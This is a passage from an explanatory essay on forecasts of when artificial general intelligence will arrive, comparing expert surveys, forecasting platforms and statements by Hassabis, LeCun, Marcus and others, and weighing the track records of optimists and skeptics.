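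The effect is even larger in real surveys. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, thousands of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The median for full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who discuss the survey in an April 2026 review for the research organization RAND, attribute the later date partly to the need for businesses to adopt the technology. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that is better at every task should also be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations, which makes the 2047 estimate less stable than it looks.

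Adoption does explain the gap between some other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Current forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the forecasts they made between April 20 and May 11, before the autumn proofs. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave his newest forecast to the *Wall Street Journal* in October.

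| Who | When | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
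| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | The site's own criteria, which are easier than many definitions | Median of about 2033 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |

The LEAP definition also requires that the system be on sale, do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor it would replace.

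The LEAP dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that it does and, if so, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who gave all these answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 50%), and that chance would not reach 50% until about 2057.

The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its account of a 2025 result after a critic showed that it had mishandled a similar question about what the panel would later think.

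AI progress was already outpacing some of the panel's short-term forecasts while the survey was open. METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% success, based on how long they take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are also too late, because software is among the fields where AI has improved fastest.

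In a survey for AAAI (2025), a report by the main scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, and the report's panel of researchers found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

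Respondents might have interpreted the survey question differently, since better memory software or a new kind of reward training could count as either scaling current approaches or a new idea. They also answered before models such as Astra existed. Most importantly, they weren't giving a date, because someone can think a new idea is needed and still expect it next year.

Hassabis comes close to this position. In January he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, much the same list as the AAAI panel's. He put AGI five to ten years away. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻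 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he was saying two to three. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is uncertain. In the worked example's terms, Hassabis seems to agree with the skeptic that something is missing but to put the chance of finding it soon much higher than 10%.

He has proposed a demanding standard, the "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. 澎湃新闻 connects his shorter forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. That progress is evidence that AI is useful in science, but it has little to do with whether a system can keep learning or remember what happened last week. Legg, his co-founder at DeepMind, has changed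 his forecast much less. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, close to what he had predicted for more than a decade.

LeCun also thinks a new idea is needed, and he expects it to take longer. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he argued that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. In an interview covered in November by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He may be right, but developers already train leading models on images as well as text, and with rewards based on the results of the models' own actions,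 so we can't infer from the limits of text alone how far those models will get. His forecast depends more on his claim that AI needs a world model.

Marcus and Chollet have both said what would count as evidence against their views. Marcus did so in his bet with Brundage, and Chollet did so by setting a standard based on tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks forecasters individually, because a group's average can change simply when different people answer. It includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might soon automate its own development. Both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, Kokotajlo from about 2027 to about 2030, and then, in 2026, moved them earlier. FutureSearch (2026) attributes the second change to rapid progress at Anthropic. For these comparisons,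 it defines AGI as the ability to automate most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people do it.

Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the dates slightly again. The group's model first estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A forecaster can estimate that date without deciding whether intelligence is general, but estimating when AGI will arrive still requires a view of what an Automated Coder would lack.

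### Which disagreements are about cognition

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the spread in forecasts to disagreement over three questions: whether present methods are enough, how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research, and how quickly it would change the economy. Language models drafted most of their review, and people then checked and revised it. The review sorts forecasters into broad positions, and the table adds how far each position depends on a claim about cognition.

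| Position | Date it implies | Claim about cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods will reach AGI with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Training at scale produces general ability |
| Deep learning needs some new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Specific abilities are missing, and developers can add them |
| Deep learning will reach fundamental limits | 2050s or later | The missing abilities need a different kind of learning |
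| AI may advance quickly, but the economy will change slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | None needed |

The question about present methods depends most on evidence about cognition, including how children learn, what animals remember and whether skills transfer. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They think both sides expect these runs to raise test scores, so the useful evidence would be whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar tasks, work out causes and solve long problems.

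The speed of AI research depends partly on cognition. Some skeptics think current systems fall short of AGI and also can't invent the designs that would reach it, because that takes creative leaps. If they are right, the skeptic's 10% in the worked example should stay low. The new construction in the Unique Games proof weakens this argument, though inventing a better way to learn may be harder than finding such a construction. Shortages of chips or time for experiments could also slow research however clever the systems are.

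Economic change depends much more on laws, liability and how companies organize work. People can also misjudge how useful AI is to them. In a METR trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but their users' misjudgment is still a reason to measure results rather than rely on what users report.

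If cognition matters this much to the first question, forecasters might be expected to consult cognitive scientists. Sarma and colleagues recommend including them, having found that forecasting relies on a narrow range of disciplines. Surveys of AI researchers are a poor guide to what cognitive scientists expect.

### The two track records

People who predicted that AGI was near have a long record of failure. Simon and Minsky were wrong by decades, and Moravec's date of 2010 passed without AGI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level and found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing, though the data were limited. In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter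 than any single human the following year, but nobody had shown such a system by the end of 2025.

Other predictions can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. The prediction about developers looks likely to fail, because companies still employ many of them. The prediction about research looks more plausible after the autumn's results, though the clearest breakthroughs were in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

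Skeptics have been wrong about particular abilities. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but he thought no text explained it. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. LeCun may still be right that they understand objects less well than a toddler does, but his example didn't show it.

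Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, and deep learning continued to progress. His complaint that deep learning systems are unreliable has held up better, and so has his advice to combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. Claude's use of the proof checker Lean is one such combination. Shevlin and colleagues' 2019 judgment of few-shot learning was out of date within a year, and Chollet's January 2026 remark about science fiction looked much too confident by November.

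Expert panels have also underestimated progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The median forecast wasn't plainly wrong, since a 60% chance by 2040 allowed for an early success, but the lower forecasts were much too low.

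Both records can be accurate. Abilities have often arrived sooner than skeptics expected, and each has turned out to be a smaller part of general intelligence than optimists hoped, as chess did for the founders of AI. A single system can refute a claim that deep learning can't do something, but a prediction of AGI by a certain year can't be refuted until that year has passed. Skeptics' mistakes therefore come to light first when progress is rapid. Famous mistakes are also a biased sample, because people rarely remember a cautious forecast that came true.

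The changes in forecasts over time are somewhat better evidence. The median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should be as likely to revise a date in one direction as the other, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people were reacting too slowly. They may also have influenced one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistake, and the companies that predict AGI soonest are often raising money to build it.

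Nobody has a record of correct AGI dates to set against these failures. The next few years will provide better evidence than the past has. Amodei's forecast about software developers can be checked in January 2027, Marcus's bet ends in December 2027, and the dates Legg and Hassabis have given fall in 2028 and 2029.
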